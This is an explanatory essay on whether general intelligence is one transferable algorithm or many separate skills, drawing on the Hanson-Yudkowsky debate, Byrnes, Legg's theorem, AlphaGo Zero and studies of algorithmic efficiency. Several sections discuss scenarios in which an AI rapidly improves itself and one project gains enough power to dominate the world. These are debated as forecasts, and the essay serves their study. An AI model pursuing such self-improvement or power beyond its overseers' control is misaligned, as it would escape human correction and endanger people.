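# Is general intelligence one algorithm or many skills? Compact and distributed models and the returns they predict

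## What the two models claim and why the difference matters

General intelligence is the ability to solve problems in many unrelated fields and to learn new ones. Humans have it, and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers want to build it into machines, but they disagree about what it consists of.

Suppose a laboratory has an AI system that plays chess, drafts legal arguments and plans chemical syntheses, all at a middling level. In one scenario, the researchers find a better way for the system to learn from its mistakes, and it improves at all three tasks. In another, they need three discoveries: a better method of judging chess positions, a better way of finding precedents, and a more accurate model of how molecules react. Each discovery helps only with its own subject. The two scenarios may produce equally good systems, but the second takes three discoveries instead of one, and the researchers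 will need another to improve the system's tax advice.

The compact model is the view that general intelligence rests on one fairly simple algorithm (a step-by-step procedure), and that improving it raises performance on nearly all tasks. The distributed model is the view that general intelligence is a large collection of partly independent skills, tools and pieces of knowledge. In the simple-learner model, which combines the two, the learning algorithm is simple, but competence lies in a large store of skills that the learner has to acquire separately.

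The choice between the two models matters most for predicting the speed of AI progress. AI research is intellectual work, so an AI system can in principle do it. Under the compact model, an improvement that helps with chess and chemistry should also help with AI research, and the improved system can then work on the next improvement. Under the distributed model, a system can become excellent at chemistry without getting better at designing its successor, and developers would have to build that skill separately. A forecast of how fast AI will advance once it does its own research therefore depends partly on a view of what intelligence is, even if the forecaster doesn't state one.

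### Investment, returns and transfer

Cognitive investment means spending resources (computing power, data, research effort) to get better at solving problems. For example, a company might rent another ten thousand processors to train its next model.

The marginal return is the extra performance or value that one more unit of investment brings. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) gives the example of a chess program that stays unchanged while its computing power keeps doubling. Each doubling lets the program look about the same number of extra moves ahead, and each seems to add about the same amount to its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. If a doubling adds 50 points (an invented figure), going from one computer to two takes one extra machine and going from 64 to 128 takes 64, but both steps add 50 points, so the return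 per extra machine has fallen to a sixty-fourth. This falling return is specific to computing power. Yudkowsky notes that chess algorithms had recently improved much faster than chess hardware, particularly after programmers began to publish their source code.

Transfer is improvement in one task that results from training or investment in another. For example, transfer occurs when learning statistics for her experiments helps a psychology student read medical trials more critically.

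A mind's architecture is its general design, and its content is the specific knowledge and skills it holds. In a chess program that learns from experience, the rule for learning is architecture and a memorised opening is content. The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) both use these terms in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, but they may not draw the line in the same place. Yudkowsky counts as architecture some things that other people might call knowledge, such as knowing to look for cause and effect in one's surroundings. Hanson uses "content" broadly, for most of the innovations that living cells, human minds, farms and factories have accumulated. Some of their disagreement over which matters more may therefore be about what belongs in each category.

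### Three meanings of “compact”

Someone who calls general intelligence compact may mean that its algorithm has a short description, that one mechanism handles every task, or that gains transfer between tasks. Someone who has established one of these claims can easily go on to argue as if they had established all three.

Even if an algorithm is short, gains in one ability may not transfer to others. That depends on whether the investment improves the algorithm or only one of its products. In natural selection, organisms vary, offspring inherit the variations, and some organisms leave more offspring than others, which is nearly the whole algorithm. Yet a mutation that sharpens an animal's eyesight does nothing for its digestion. Sexual reproduction, by contrast, changes the process of selection itself. Yudkowsky thinks that it made evolution faster, though he concedes that the speedup is hard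 to observe, and a faster process can improve both eyesight and digestion.

A single mechanism also does not guarantee transfer. If the laboratory runs one learning program separately on chess games, court judgments and records of chemical reactions, and stores each result in its own file, cleaner reaction data will improve only the chemistry. Even a better version of the program might help unevenly, because a system missing half the court records would gain more from those records than from a better way to study the ones it has.

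Returns depend directly on transfer. If an advance takes a year of work and raises performance in fifty fields, the researchers get fifty gains from that year. With no transfer, they get one gain, and each of the other forty-nine takes about another year. The length of the algorithm's description and the number of mechanisms don't affect this calculation.

Gains can also transfer in a system that is not otherwise compact. For example, faster processors speed up a program with hundreds of unrelated parts. Hanson suggests that people may be similar, in that an overall resource in brain chemistry could improve many abilities together without any special architecture.

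A researcher who knows that gains transfer between tasks can tell how many tasks an improvement will reach, but not how large the next improvement will be or how much it will cost. One of the positions Yudkowsky lays out in 2013 is that most interesting tasks require exponentially more computing power for each equal step in performance. Even a perfectly general algorithm could face this limit. All tasks would improve together, but each additional unit of computing power would improve them by less.

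### Where the dispute came from

The dispute grew out of an argument by the statistician I. J. Good in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better machine than people can. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make.

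Good defined his machine as one that surpasses people at every intellectual activity, which includes designing machines. His argument therefore does not depend on whether one improvement or ten thousand produced the machine. If a machine is strong in some fields and weak in others, his conclusion does not follow without an estimate of how much strength in one field carries over to another.

In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether a generally intelligent AI could improve itself very quickly, which they called “foom”, in a long series of posts on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Hanson opened by asking what would persuade an investor to back UberTool, an imaginary company whose tools improve one another until it can dominate most industries. By December the debate had turned to how minds are built. Yudkowsky was asking how much of the AI problem “compresses to large insights” and how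 much is unavoidable detail. On 10 December Hanson complained that Yudkowsky's case for rapid growth left open “the relative contribution of architecture and content in minds”. The next day Yudkowsky posted a bare list of his positions, including that intelligence is mostly about architecture.

Hanson has kept to the opposite view. After a face-to-face debate with Yudkowsky in 2011, he wrote that future machines will owe their abilities mainly to content and computing power. In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he similarly said that the key to intelligence is having many tools, none of them fully general.

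Kaj Sotala, who summarised the exchange for Hanson and Yudkowsky's book, reports how likely they thought it was that a single hand-coded AI would change suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the probability below 1%, and Yudkowsky put it above 10%. These figures are a poor measure of belief in the distributed and compact models, because the scenario also requires speed, surprise and a single winner.

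Yudkowsky's 2013 report moved the argument from how minds are designed to how much is gained by improving them. He wrote that the key issue is returns on cognitive reinvestment. Reinvestment means using the ability gained from one investment to produce the next gain in ability. For example, an AI that has become a better programmer might rewrite part of its own code. He quotes a similar condition from the philosopher David Chalmers, the “proportionality thesis”, which says that among systems of a certain class, an increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design. Yudkowsky, who did not claim to know the true rate of return, wanted each side to state its position as a curve of returns on investment, so that past observations of chess programs, computer chips and human evolution could prove some of the curves wrong.

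He was also wary of the word “intelligence”. He defines it as “efficient cross-domain optimization”, roughly the ability to steer events towards preferred outcomes in many fields without wasting computation. But he regarded any such definition as part of a theory. An early scientist who defined fire as the release of phlogiston, a substance that does not exist, would have assumed an answer to the question of why fire is hot. Similarly, anyone who defines intelligence as one thing that works across fields has partly assumed the compact model's claim that one mechanism produces it.

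### Two uses of “distributed”

In its section on “local” and “distributed” intelligence explosions, the 2013 report uses “distributed” to describe how widely AI projects share in one another's progress, not to describe separate skills. At the local extreme, a few leading projects keep most of their research to themselves, their systems differ too much to trade improvements, and one project pulls away from the rest. At the global extreme, a great many projects have systems that trade code and discoveries freely, and none gets far ahead. Yudkowsky says human ancestors left chimpanzees behind because their genetic innovations never reached the chimpanzee gene pool. By contrast, China's economy was growing at about 8% a year against Australia's 3% because China could cheaply import knowledge others had produced.

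The distributed model describes how gains spread between skills, which is a separate question from how many AI projects share in progress. Every laboratory could improve at every task if a university published a compact algorithm in full, while a company that quietly gathered ten thousand specialised skills could hold a commanding lead even with no transfer between them. In *What are reasonable AI fears*, Hanson (2023) lists technologies that broadly improve abilities separately from powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for a long time, and he considers both rare.

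The compact model still gives some reason to expect a single winner, because strong transfer raises returns. Yudkowsky leans towards a local explosion mostly because he expects large returns on reinvestment. He illustrates this with a case he considers implausible: if a simple trick gave its finder superintelligence within five seconds, no rival would be likely to find it in the same five seconds. If returns are modest and the algorithm is widely published, the compact model no longer gives that reason to expect a single winner.

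## The case for one transferable algorithm

People who hold the compact model start from the range of things one human mind can learn. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can study both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. Yudkowsky uses this comparison to explain "cross-domain" in his definition of intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization".

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was an optimiser too, because it steered the board towards winning positions. A more powerful optimiser hits a narrower target, such as an argument with a higher chance of persuading its audience or a chip that does more calculations per second. Deep Blue could hit narrow targets only in chess, while natural selection hits them in every part of biology, but slowly. Human engineers also work across fields, and they need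 much less time and computation than natural selection does, which is why the definition includes "efficient". Yudkowsky suggests that people save effort by reasoning about many possible designs at once, but he treats this as a hypothesis about humans, not as part of the definition.

The engineer's dam is good evidence against a mind made only of fixed instincts. It is weaker evidence for a single algorithm, because the engineer may have spent years acquiring separate knowledge of water pressure, materials and geometry. The compact model also requires that the engineer learned all these subjects with one procedure, and that a better version of that procedure would have made the engineer better at all of them.

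Yudkowsky thinks a better algorithm also raises the return on added hardware. Suppose a chess program examines 36 moves in every position. To look one move further ahead, it needs 36 times the computing power, or a little over five doublings. If programmers find a safe way to ignore all but six of the moves, looking one move further takes only six times the computing power, or about two and a half doublings. Each doubling of hardware now adds twice as much depth. If the programmers only made the original program run ten times faster, it would gain some depth once, but each later doubling would add the same amount as before.

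Under the compact model, a single discovery could make extra processors more valuable in every field at once. Yudkowsky also sees support in the hominid record, where he thinks evolution did not need exponentially more effort for each gain in cognition.

### Byrnes's undiscovered core

In *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and that nobody has found it yet. He thinks large language models (LLMs), the text-trained systems behind today's chatbots, lack this core, and that their developers compensate with vast amounts of computing power and engineering work. As a sign that something was missing, he pointed out that no existing AI came close to founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help, whereas groups of people can do this without help from any other intelligent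 species.

His main evidence that the core exists is the human brain, especially its outer layer, the cortex, which he thinks is a mostly uniform learning algorithm. People invented farming, science and rockets with one brain design, and the instructions for that design have to fit into the genome.

Suppose a manufacturer wants AI to take over an industrial design process. As Byrnes describes the debate, economists expect people to do a lot of research and development to adapt the AI to the job. Researchers who focus on LLMs expect other AI systems to do that work eventually. Byrnes expects the work to be unnecessary, because an AI with the core would figure out the job itself. Similarly, a person who has never steered a remote-controlled robot improves rapidly within a few hours, without anyone redesigning their brain first.

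Byrnes does not expect such an AI to know every subject from the start. If its training left out cryptocurrency, it might be unable to answer a question about it. But he expects that after a day of reading and experimenting with code, it would understand the subject more deeply than any human expert. His position allows for many acquired skills, but it still fits the compact model because he believes the core algorithm would acquire them quickly and with few resources.

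Byrnes offers rough numbers, which he presents as guesses. An AI that thinks as well and as fast as a human could learn from scratch on something like one gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the computing power that developers were using to train LLMs in 2022. Once this new kind of AI does anything impressive, it would take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research to reach superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than humans in essentially all fields. He says the forecast scenario *AI 2027* assumes millions of person-years for the same progress. He expects that progress to take at most about two years, and he does not rule out that it could happen in a single training run. He thinks general AI is probably 5 to 25 years away.

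Byrnes's low research figure follows from how he thinks such an AI would learn. An LLM gets most of its ability by imitating human writing, so it improves quickly until it reaches the limits of what people already know. An AI with the core would have to work things out for itself, as children in Nicaragua did when they created a sign language with its own grammar. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, a game-playing program that learns from scratch. Getting AlphaZero to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but very little more is needed to take it far above any human. For the same reason, he expects a sudden advance even if the AI never works on improving itself.

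Critics may reply that if such a powerful algorithm existed, someone would have found it already, given the money at stake. Byrnes concedes that such sudden breakthroughs are rare in very profitable technologies, though he names a few things that people could have invented much earlier, including wheels on suitcases. Another objection is that some necessary ingredient may be slow to improve, but Byrnes cannot see what that ingredient would be.

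One candidate is experience of the world. His cryptocurrency example suits his case because an AI can read about the subject and test code entirely on a computer. To find out whether a new drug damages the liver after a year of use, the AI may have to wait a year, however good its algorithm is.

His view is hard to test against existing systems. Many people describe LLM progress as a long series of algorithmic improvements, which does not suggest a simple core. In a note added in July 2026, Byrnes called this account somewhat misleading. He wrote that, to the extent it is true, it is true because LLMs rely on data and computing power, and that it would not apply to AI that works like a brain. He also predicts that LLMs will never manage projects such as building a large company on their own. If they do, general intelligence does not require the core he has in mind.

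### Short specifications that no computer can run

Byrnes cannot show anyone his algorithm. Mathematicians can write down short and fully general methods for learning, but no computer can run them exactly.

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described a method for predicting the next digit in any sequence of 0s and 1s. It combines the predictions of every computer program that could have printed the digits so far. A program that is L bits long gets a weight of 2<sup>−L</sup>, so each extra bit halves its influence. Suppose the sequence so far is 010101. One program repeats "01" for ever and is 20 bits long. Another prints 010101 and then only 1s, and is 30 bits long. The first has 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, times the weight of the second, so its prediction of a 0 far outweighs the second's prediction of a 1. If the next digit is a 1, the method drops the first program and keeps the second.

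Solomonoff's method eventually learns any sequence that a program can generate, and it needs no prior knowledge of the subject. But it requires identifying which programs would eventually print the right digits. Some programs run forever without printing another digit, and no general procedure can identify all of them, so the method cannot be implemented exactly.

Marcus Hutter extended the idea from prediction to action. His ideal agent, AIXI, considers every program that could be producing its surroundings and fits its experience so far. It weights these programs by length, as Solomonoff did, and chooses the action with the highest expected future reward. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) describes AIXI as a “sound and complete mathematical model for a super intelligent agent”. AIXI relies on Solomonoff's method, so no computer can run it exactly either. Programmers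 have built a scaled-down version that runs on ordinary machines, but it learned only very simple patterns from realistic amounts of data.

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, also turned informal definitions of intelligence into a formal measure. They score an agent by adding up its results in every environment that a program can generate:

intelligence = the sum over all environments of 2<sup>−K</sup> × V

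K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment, and V is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. An environment that takes 10 bits to specify counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20. The measure is close to a mathematical version of Yudkowsky's "cross-domain", but it leaves out his condition that intelligence be efficient. It also ignores how the agent works internally, so a system with a million unrelated skills would score as highly as one with a single algorithm if both earned the same rewards.

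Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár (2010), in *How Intelligible is Intelligence?*, point out that general-purpose learners of this kind fit easily into 100 lines of Python. They count this as a sign of some simple structure in intelligence, but say it does not show whether an equally general learner could run on realistic hardware, or whether such a learner would be simple. They also describe a method of Hutter's that finds a nearly optimal program for any problem in a class. Its running time is within a factor of five of the best provable limit, plus a fixed delay so large that the method is useless in practice.

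### Legg's theorem

No computer can run Solomonoff's method. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, showed that other short programs are limited in how closely they can match it. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) considers programs with unlimited time, memory and data that read the first part of a sequence and guess the next digit. A program has learned a sequence if, after some point, it never guesses wrong again.

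Legg measures the complexity of a sequence by the length of the shortest program that prints it, which mathematicians call its Kolmogorov complexity. A million alternating 0s and 1s have low complexity because a short program can print them, while a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity because the shortest program usually has to list them.

His proof begins with a sequence designed to defeat a particular predictor. Take any predictor, and write a second program that runs it and always prints the opposite of its guess. If the predictor guesses 1, the second program prints 0, and the predictor reads that 0 before guessing again. The predictor gets every digit wrong. Yet the sequence is barely more complex than the predictor, because the program that prints it is the predictor plus a few lines that reverse its guesses.

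Suppose a predictor can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits. It cannot learn the sequence that reverses its own guesses, so that sequence must have a complexity above n. Since the sequence is at most a few lines of code more complex than the predictor, the predictor's own complexity must be at least about n. If those lines take 100 bits, a predictor that learns every sequence with a complexity of up to a million bits must be at least about 999,900 bits long. Legg also shows that a predictor only slightly longer than n bits can learn all the sequences up to that complexity, so this limit is close to the true requirement.

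The theorem applies to predictors that learn *every* sequence up to some level of complexity. A short predictor can still learn particular sequences that are far more complex than itself. If a sequence starts with a billion random digits and is all zeros after that, a program that always guesses 0 makes many mistakes on the random digits but none afterward. A slightly longer program can learn any repeating pattern, however long and irregular the repeated block is.

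### What the theorem leaves open

The compact model only requires an algorithm that can learn chemistry, law, engineering and the other things people care about, not one that can learn everything. Legg's own results suggest that these subjects could be much easier to learn than the worst case.

Legg shows that one short, fixed predictor can learn any sequence for which some program prints the first n digits in fewer than 2<sup>n</sup> steps, once n is large enough. This limit is so loose that it allows about 10<sup>30</sup> steps for the first 100 digits, which would take a computer doing a billion billion steps per second about 40,000 years. The sequences that no short predictor can learn are therefore practically impossible to produce.

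The short predictor is also practically impossible to run. After reading n digits, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2<sup>n+1</sup> steps each. For only 50 digits, that is about 5 × 10<sup>30</sup> steps, which would take the same computer about 160,000 years. The compact model needs an algorithm that is general, short and fast enough to use.

Legg's argument still works for fast predictors, when researchers count running time as well as length. If a predictor answers within a second, a program that outputs the opposite of each guess needs only slightly more than a second per digit. Every usable predictor therefore has some easily generated sequence that it cannot learn. The same is true of every human forecaster if human brains are equivalent to computer programs. But such a sequence has to be built around the predictor it defeats, and chemical reactions don't depend on what a particular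 AI expects. A rival with a copy of the AI could try to exploit this weakness, but that is a much narrower problem than being unable to learn chemistry.

Defenders of a compact core can also point out that a short learner may become complex by absorbing data. Legg's theorem already allows a predictor unlimited digits of the sequence it is trying to learn, so those digits do not raise the limit on what it can predict, but other data can. If a 100-kilobyte program reads a large library and stores what it learns, the program and its stored knowledge together form a much more complex predictor than the original program, and Legg's limit applies to the combination.

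More complexity does not guarantee more ability, however. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Complexity and Intelligence*, made this point about a similar theorem, which shows that a program that can tell whether each program up to a given size will eventually stop must itself have about that much complexity. Some people concluded that an AI without outside information could not improve itself, since its complexity could not increase. Yudkowsky replied that adding random bits to a mind would make it more complex but no better at mathematics. He also argued that a 400-bit program with unlimited computing power might simulate a universe in which civilisations arise and do science for trillions of years. Those civilisations could far surpass any single human mind, even though describing one human brain would take far more than 400 bits.

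The amount of complexity a useful learner would need also matters. The predictor of about a million bits in the example above would occupy about 125 kilobytes, less than many photographs. Legg would count it as complex compared with a 1,000-bit program, but an engineer might be delighted to find a general learning algorithm that small. The theorem does not establish how many bits would be enough for chemistry or tax law.

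Whether a small and fast learner exists depends partly on the world. Salamon and colleagues discuss the "No Free Lunch" theorems, which show that with limited data, one learning algorithm can beat another only if its assumptions suit the environment. An algorithm built on the assumption that the future will resemble the past does well where patterns last and badly where they reverse. A single algorithm can therefore work in many fields only if those fields share regularities it can exploit. After considering theory, animal evolution and the history of AI, Salamon and colleagues conclude that the evidence "weakly" favours simple principles over a collection of special tricks.

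Even if a good general algorithm exists, researchers might not find it by working out an elegant theory. Legg proved that beyond a certain complexity, which he put on the order of 1,000 bits, nobody can prove that a given predictor learns every sequence up to that complexity, even when it does. He expected work on very general predictors to become mainly experimental. If a core of the kind Byrnes describes exists, people could still discover it by studying brains or testing small programs.

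### The argument over AlphaGo Zero

In 2017, Google's DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero, a simple, fast and very strong learner, although it played only the board game Go. Earlier versions of AlphaGo used two neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting large numbers of internal connections. One network suggested moves and the other judged positions. AlphaGo Zero used a single network, and its designers gave it no human games to learn from and no handcrafted features of Go. It learned by playing against itself and surpassed human players after three days.

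Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took this as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. People had built up their knowledge of Go over centuries, and DeepMind's program became stronger after its designers discarded all of it. As Yudkowsky understood him, Hanson had expected such accumulated knowledge to hinder rapid gains. Hanson had also expected AI companies to depend on specialised components from many suppliers, which would keep any one company from getting far ahead, but AlphaGo Zero did not need such components.

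The speed impressed Yudkowsky as well. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far stronger than any human, without any AI improving its own design. He wrote that he had lost money betting against such fast progress. He acknowledged that AlphaGo Zero was not a general AI, and that Go is a closed system in which a program can learn everything by playing itself. But he thought that if AI progress had to be slow and specific to each field, Go programs should not have progressed this way.

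Hanson replied that computer scientists had been finding simple, general tools for decades. Programs can sort lists far better than people, and linear regression, a standard statistical method, makes better predictions than people on many problems. None of these tools had brought computers close to human-level general intelligence. He accepted AlphaGo Zero as a valuable new tool of the same kind and expected researchers to find more. In his experience, though, people solve most problems by combining many simple tools, and the combinations become so complicated that managing them is the main difficulty. He thought the best evidence would come from the complexity of systems with very broad abilities, such as the human brain, and that little could be learned about them from one program with one main tool.

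Hanson is right that success at Go is weak evidence of how complex a general system has to be. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, both players can see the whole board, and a computer can play millions of games quickly. A company trying to design a better drug has none of these advantages. Even so, AlphaGo Zero is more than another tool on Hanson's list, because DeepMind made a capable system stronger by removing parts. If most of the system's ability had come from accumulated details about Go, removing them should have weakened it.

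AlphaGo Zero also provides only limited evidence of transfer. DeepMind's training procedure could produce a player for another board game, so an improvement in the procedure might help with several games. But the new network would have to learn its game from scratch, because the Go network's skills would not carry over.

A few years later, Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, commented on Yudkowsky's post that much of its argument also applied to the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. With a simple, widely available design and a great deal of computing power, they had beaten many specialised programs without task-specific training. This is evidence that a simple design can acquire many abilities, and it partly answers the complaint that Go is only one game. But unlike AlphaGo Zero, which succeeded without human knowledge, the GPT models learned from huge amounts of human writing. They therefore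 do not show that a simple design can do without the accumulated knowledge that Hanson considers so important.

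## The case for many separate skills

Hanson uses "intelligence" to mean the ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many tasks. On this definition, a mind is intelligent in roughly the way a city is prosperous. A city's average income rises when its bakeries, port and hospitals earn more, but no single part of the city produces its prosperity. Hanson thinks that a mind's intelligence also has no single source that a small team of researchers could find and improve.

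If getting better at one task does little to improve performance on others, developers can raise average performance across tasks only by improving many abilities separately. Hanson expects real systems to be something like this. He thinks a system with a wide range of abilities probably needs thousands of good modules, separate parts that each do one kind of job. A system much better at innovating would need much better versions of thousands of modules, which he considers far too much work for one project.

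Hanson's definition of intelligence as an average does not by itself establish any of this. A car's speed can also be averaged over a hundred roads, yet a stronger engine raises it on nearly all of them. Yudkowsky's warning that any definition of intelligence is part of a theory applies to Hanson's definition too.

### The comparison with "betterness"

In 2011, Hanson wrote a parody in which someone discovers a general theory of "betterness" and uses it to improve his health, his work habits and the theory itself. After a few rounds, he is so much better than everyone else at business, politics and war that he can take over the world. Nobody fears this, because nobody expects one theory to cover subjects as different as jokes and armies. Hanson thinks a comprehensive theory of intelligence would be much the same as one of betterness. He says such theories could exist but are unlikely to add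 great power.

One reader objected that the comparison fails because a better cup of tea and a better planet have nothing in common except that people prefer them, so no mechanism could produce both. Mental tasks may have more in common. For example, proving a theorem and planning a journey both involve searching through possible next steps, so a better way of searching might help with both.

The objection answers the parody well, but it shows only that intelligence *could* have a common mechanism. Physical health may be a fairer comparison than betterness. Health is an average over organs that work in quite different ways. Most medicines treat only one or two of these organs, but regular exercise improves many at once. If intelligence is like health, researchers might find a few improvements that help almost everywhere and then have to solve the remaining problems one by one.

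### Specific tools and accumulated detail

Hanson's positive evidence comes mostly from outside the study of minds. In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he said that in industry, education and competition between nations, most of the value of people's tools, including their knowledge, lies in the more specific ones. For example, a plumber uses arithmetic on every job, but her customers pay mainly for what she knows about particular valves, pipes and building rules.

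Suppose her arithmetic is worth $10 an hour and she also has 900 specific pieces of knowledge worth 10 cents an hour each. Improving her arithmetic by 20% adds $2 an hour. Improving all her specific knowledge by 20% adds $18, but takes 900 separate improvements. Arithmetic is still the best single investment, worth as much as a hundred of the others. Hanson argues that few investments are like it, so most of the possible gains come from the many small improvements.

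Hanson accepts that intelligence could be an exception. Researchers may have found only small improvements so far because they have not yet reached the "mother lode". But he asks why anyone should expect one, and he suspects that people who do are thinking of brilliant academics. They look at the mathematician John von Neumann and assume he had about five things that were better than other people's, because 100,000 seems absurd. Hanson thinks companies and living organisms are better guides, and that they succeed through many small advantages.

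This argument leaves out that the plumber had to learn about all those valves. If she learns quickly, the benefit is counted as knowledge of valves, so adding up the value of existing tools does not show how much a better learner would be worth.

*Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces a similar argument from Hanson, who compares brains to cities, bacteria and economies and says that in all of these, architecture matters less than a mass of capable detail. A copy of London's street plan in an empty field would not have London's economy. He also says that high-level architecture had made only a modest difference to the performance of AI systems in 60 years of research, and that new proposals for it were becoming rarer. Hanson was an AI researcher for nine years, and he recalls no architecture that did hugely better than the other reasonable choices.

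A reader complained that Hanson's sources support his confident statements far less strongly than he implies, and Muehlhauser agreed. The statement about architecture also faced a difficult test almost immediately, when researchers at Google published the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's large language models, in 2017.

### Are most innovations small?

Hanson calls progress "lumpy" if it comes in a few large steps, and he thinks most progress is not lumpy. He gives the example of locomotives. Since about 1800, the speed and energy efficiency of the best ones available have improved in steps of different sizes, but the largest steps made up a small part of the total improvement. He says academic citations follow a similar pattern in every field, with the few most-cited papers receiving only a small fraction of all citations.

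Older evidence from computer science supports his view. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) describes a 2013 study by Katja Grace of several decades of progress in chess, Go, physics simulations and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving. She found that better algorithms had contributed roughly 50% to 100% as much as better hardware, mostly through small improvements that produced fairly smooth progress over the years. Grace cautioned that her figures were probably optimistic and depended heavily on judgement.

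Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, investigated which innovations had made language models more efficient to train. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms reduced the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* examines an estimated 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. The researchers began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to measure how much it contributes. They changed one component of a small transformer at a time, such as the method for telling the network where each word stands in the text, and measured how much computing power each version needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the changes improved efficiency by less than a factor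 of two. All the changes together, including the transformer design itself, made training 7.9 times as efficient as with an LSTM, a leading type of language network before the transformer. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a factor of 21.7, so some of the improvements must have overlapped. Even with other researchers' estimates for innovations they had not tested, the total was below 100.

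Their next experiments varied the size of the models. They compared LSTMs, modern transformers and transformers with older components, using networks of about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that a network learns). They fitted the results to this formula:

error − 1.9 = A × C<sup>−α</sup>

C is the computing power used in training, A is a constant, and 1.9 is the error that no model could avoid on this text. The exponent α measures how quickly the avoidable error falls as computing power grows. For the modern transformer α was 0.093, which means each doubling of computing power removed about 6.2% of the avoidable error. For the older transformer α was 0.089 and each doubling removed about 6.0%, and for the LSTM α was 0.067 and each doubling removed about 4.5%.

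These small differences build up over many doublings. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the modern transformer to reach one level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues call the switch from LSTMs to transformers scale-dependent, because its benefit grows with computing power. The newer transformer components, by contrast, gave about the same benefit at every size tested.

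The second scale-dependent change was a new way of dividing computing power between larger models and more training text. Developers had been following a rule that gave too little weight to extra text, and this mistake became more costly as models grew. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the benefit of correcting it from published formulas. They then estimated what each change was worth at the computing power of a leading model in 2023:

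| Change | Gain in efficiency | Doublings | Share of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to transformer | 352 times | 8.5 | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and text | 3.7 times | 1.9 | 16% |
| Smaller changes together | 2.6 times | 1.4 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 times | 11.7 | 100% |

The gains multiply, so it makes sense to compare them in doublings. On this measure, two changes produced 88% of the progress the study could explain, and the small ones produced the rest.

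The total is very uncertain because it projects results from small networks to vastly larger ones. If the measured gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents is off by 25%, the total could be anything from 485 to 35,860, and a less cautious projection gives an even wider range. The two large changes account for most of the progress in all these cases. The study also falls short of the earlier estimate of 22,000 by a factor of about 6.5, and many small innovations that nobody tested may explain some of this gap. Even if they explain all of it, the two large changes still produced nearly three-quarters of the doublings.

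### What this does to Hanson's prediction

Hanson told AI Impacts that examples of single innovations that greatly improved a system could change his view of intelligence. The transformer is one. At least for this period and this kind of system, it contradicts his expectation that most progress comes from small gains. It is also hard to reconcile with his claim that architecture makes only a modest difference. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that future progress may also depend on finding fundamentally new architectures.

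Hanson was more successful with his claim that progress in algorithms seems to depend on progress in hardware. A small laboratory that switched from LSTMs to transformers would have gained a factor of about eight in efficiency. Only companies that kept buying more computing power gained a factor of hundreds, and they gained it gradually. One large innovation can therefore look like years of steady progress. For example, a series of ever-larger transformers with one extra efficiency feature appears to gain about 63% a year relative to LSTMs. It gains nothing from year to year relative to ordinary transformers, because every model in the series has the same twofold advantage over them.

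This affects forecasts of sudden jumps in AI abilities. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if there is enough computing power to use them. Even if AI systems then invented far better algorithms, their progress would be limited until developers built more computers. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that scale-dependence could support arguments for or against an intelligence explosion, depending on a forecaster's other assumptions.

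The 12% figure may also understate the importance of the small changes. Some of them saved little computing power but made training more stable, and a very large transformer is useless if its training fails halfway through. Hanson said in the same interview that big insights usually need many small ones to make them work.

Hanson's preference for content over architecture holds up better than his claim about small gains. The scaling experiments used the same collection of web text to train every network, so they could not measure the effect of different text. A better architecture helped the networks learn more from that text, but people still had to write the text.

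### Chollet on minds and their surroundings

In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued that intelligence is situational. A brain is only one part of a system that includes a body, an environment and other people, and it works well because it suits the rest of that system. He suggested that a human brain placed in the body of an octopus on the sea floor might not even learn to control the eight arms before it died.

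Human babies are born with reflexes such as sucking and grasping, which would be useless to an animal without a mouth or hands. Chollet thought that human intelligence as a whole is similarly specialised for the problem of being human.

Chollet also argued that the environment limits what even an excellent brain can do. A person with von Neumann's talents who was born 10,000 years ago could not have worked on computers, since there was no mathematics to learn and nobody to build the machine. Most people with very high IQs today do not make great discoveries either. Chollet concluded that if people improve only the brain, something else will soon limit what it can do. In his view, most human ability is stored outside individual brains, in books, tools and institutions.

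This is a strong objection to the view that a clever algorithm is enough, but a weaker argument for separate skills. The talented person born 10,000 years ago might have been better than her neighbours at hunting, toolmaking and settling disputes, even if she never did any mathematics. A poor environment can hold back every skill at once without making them independent.

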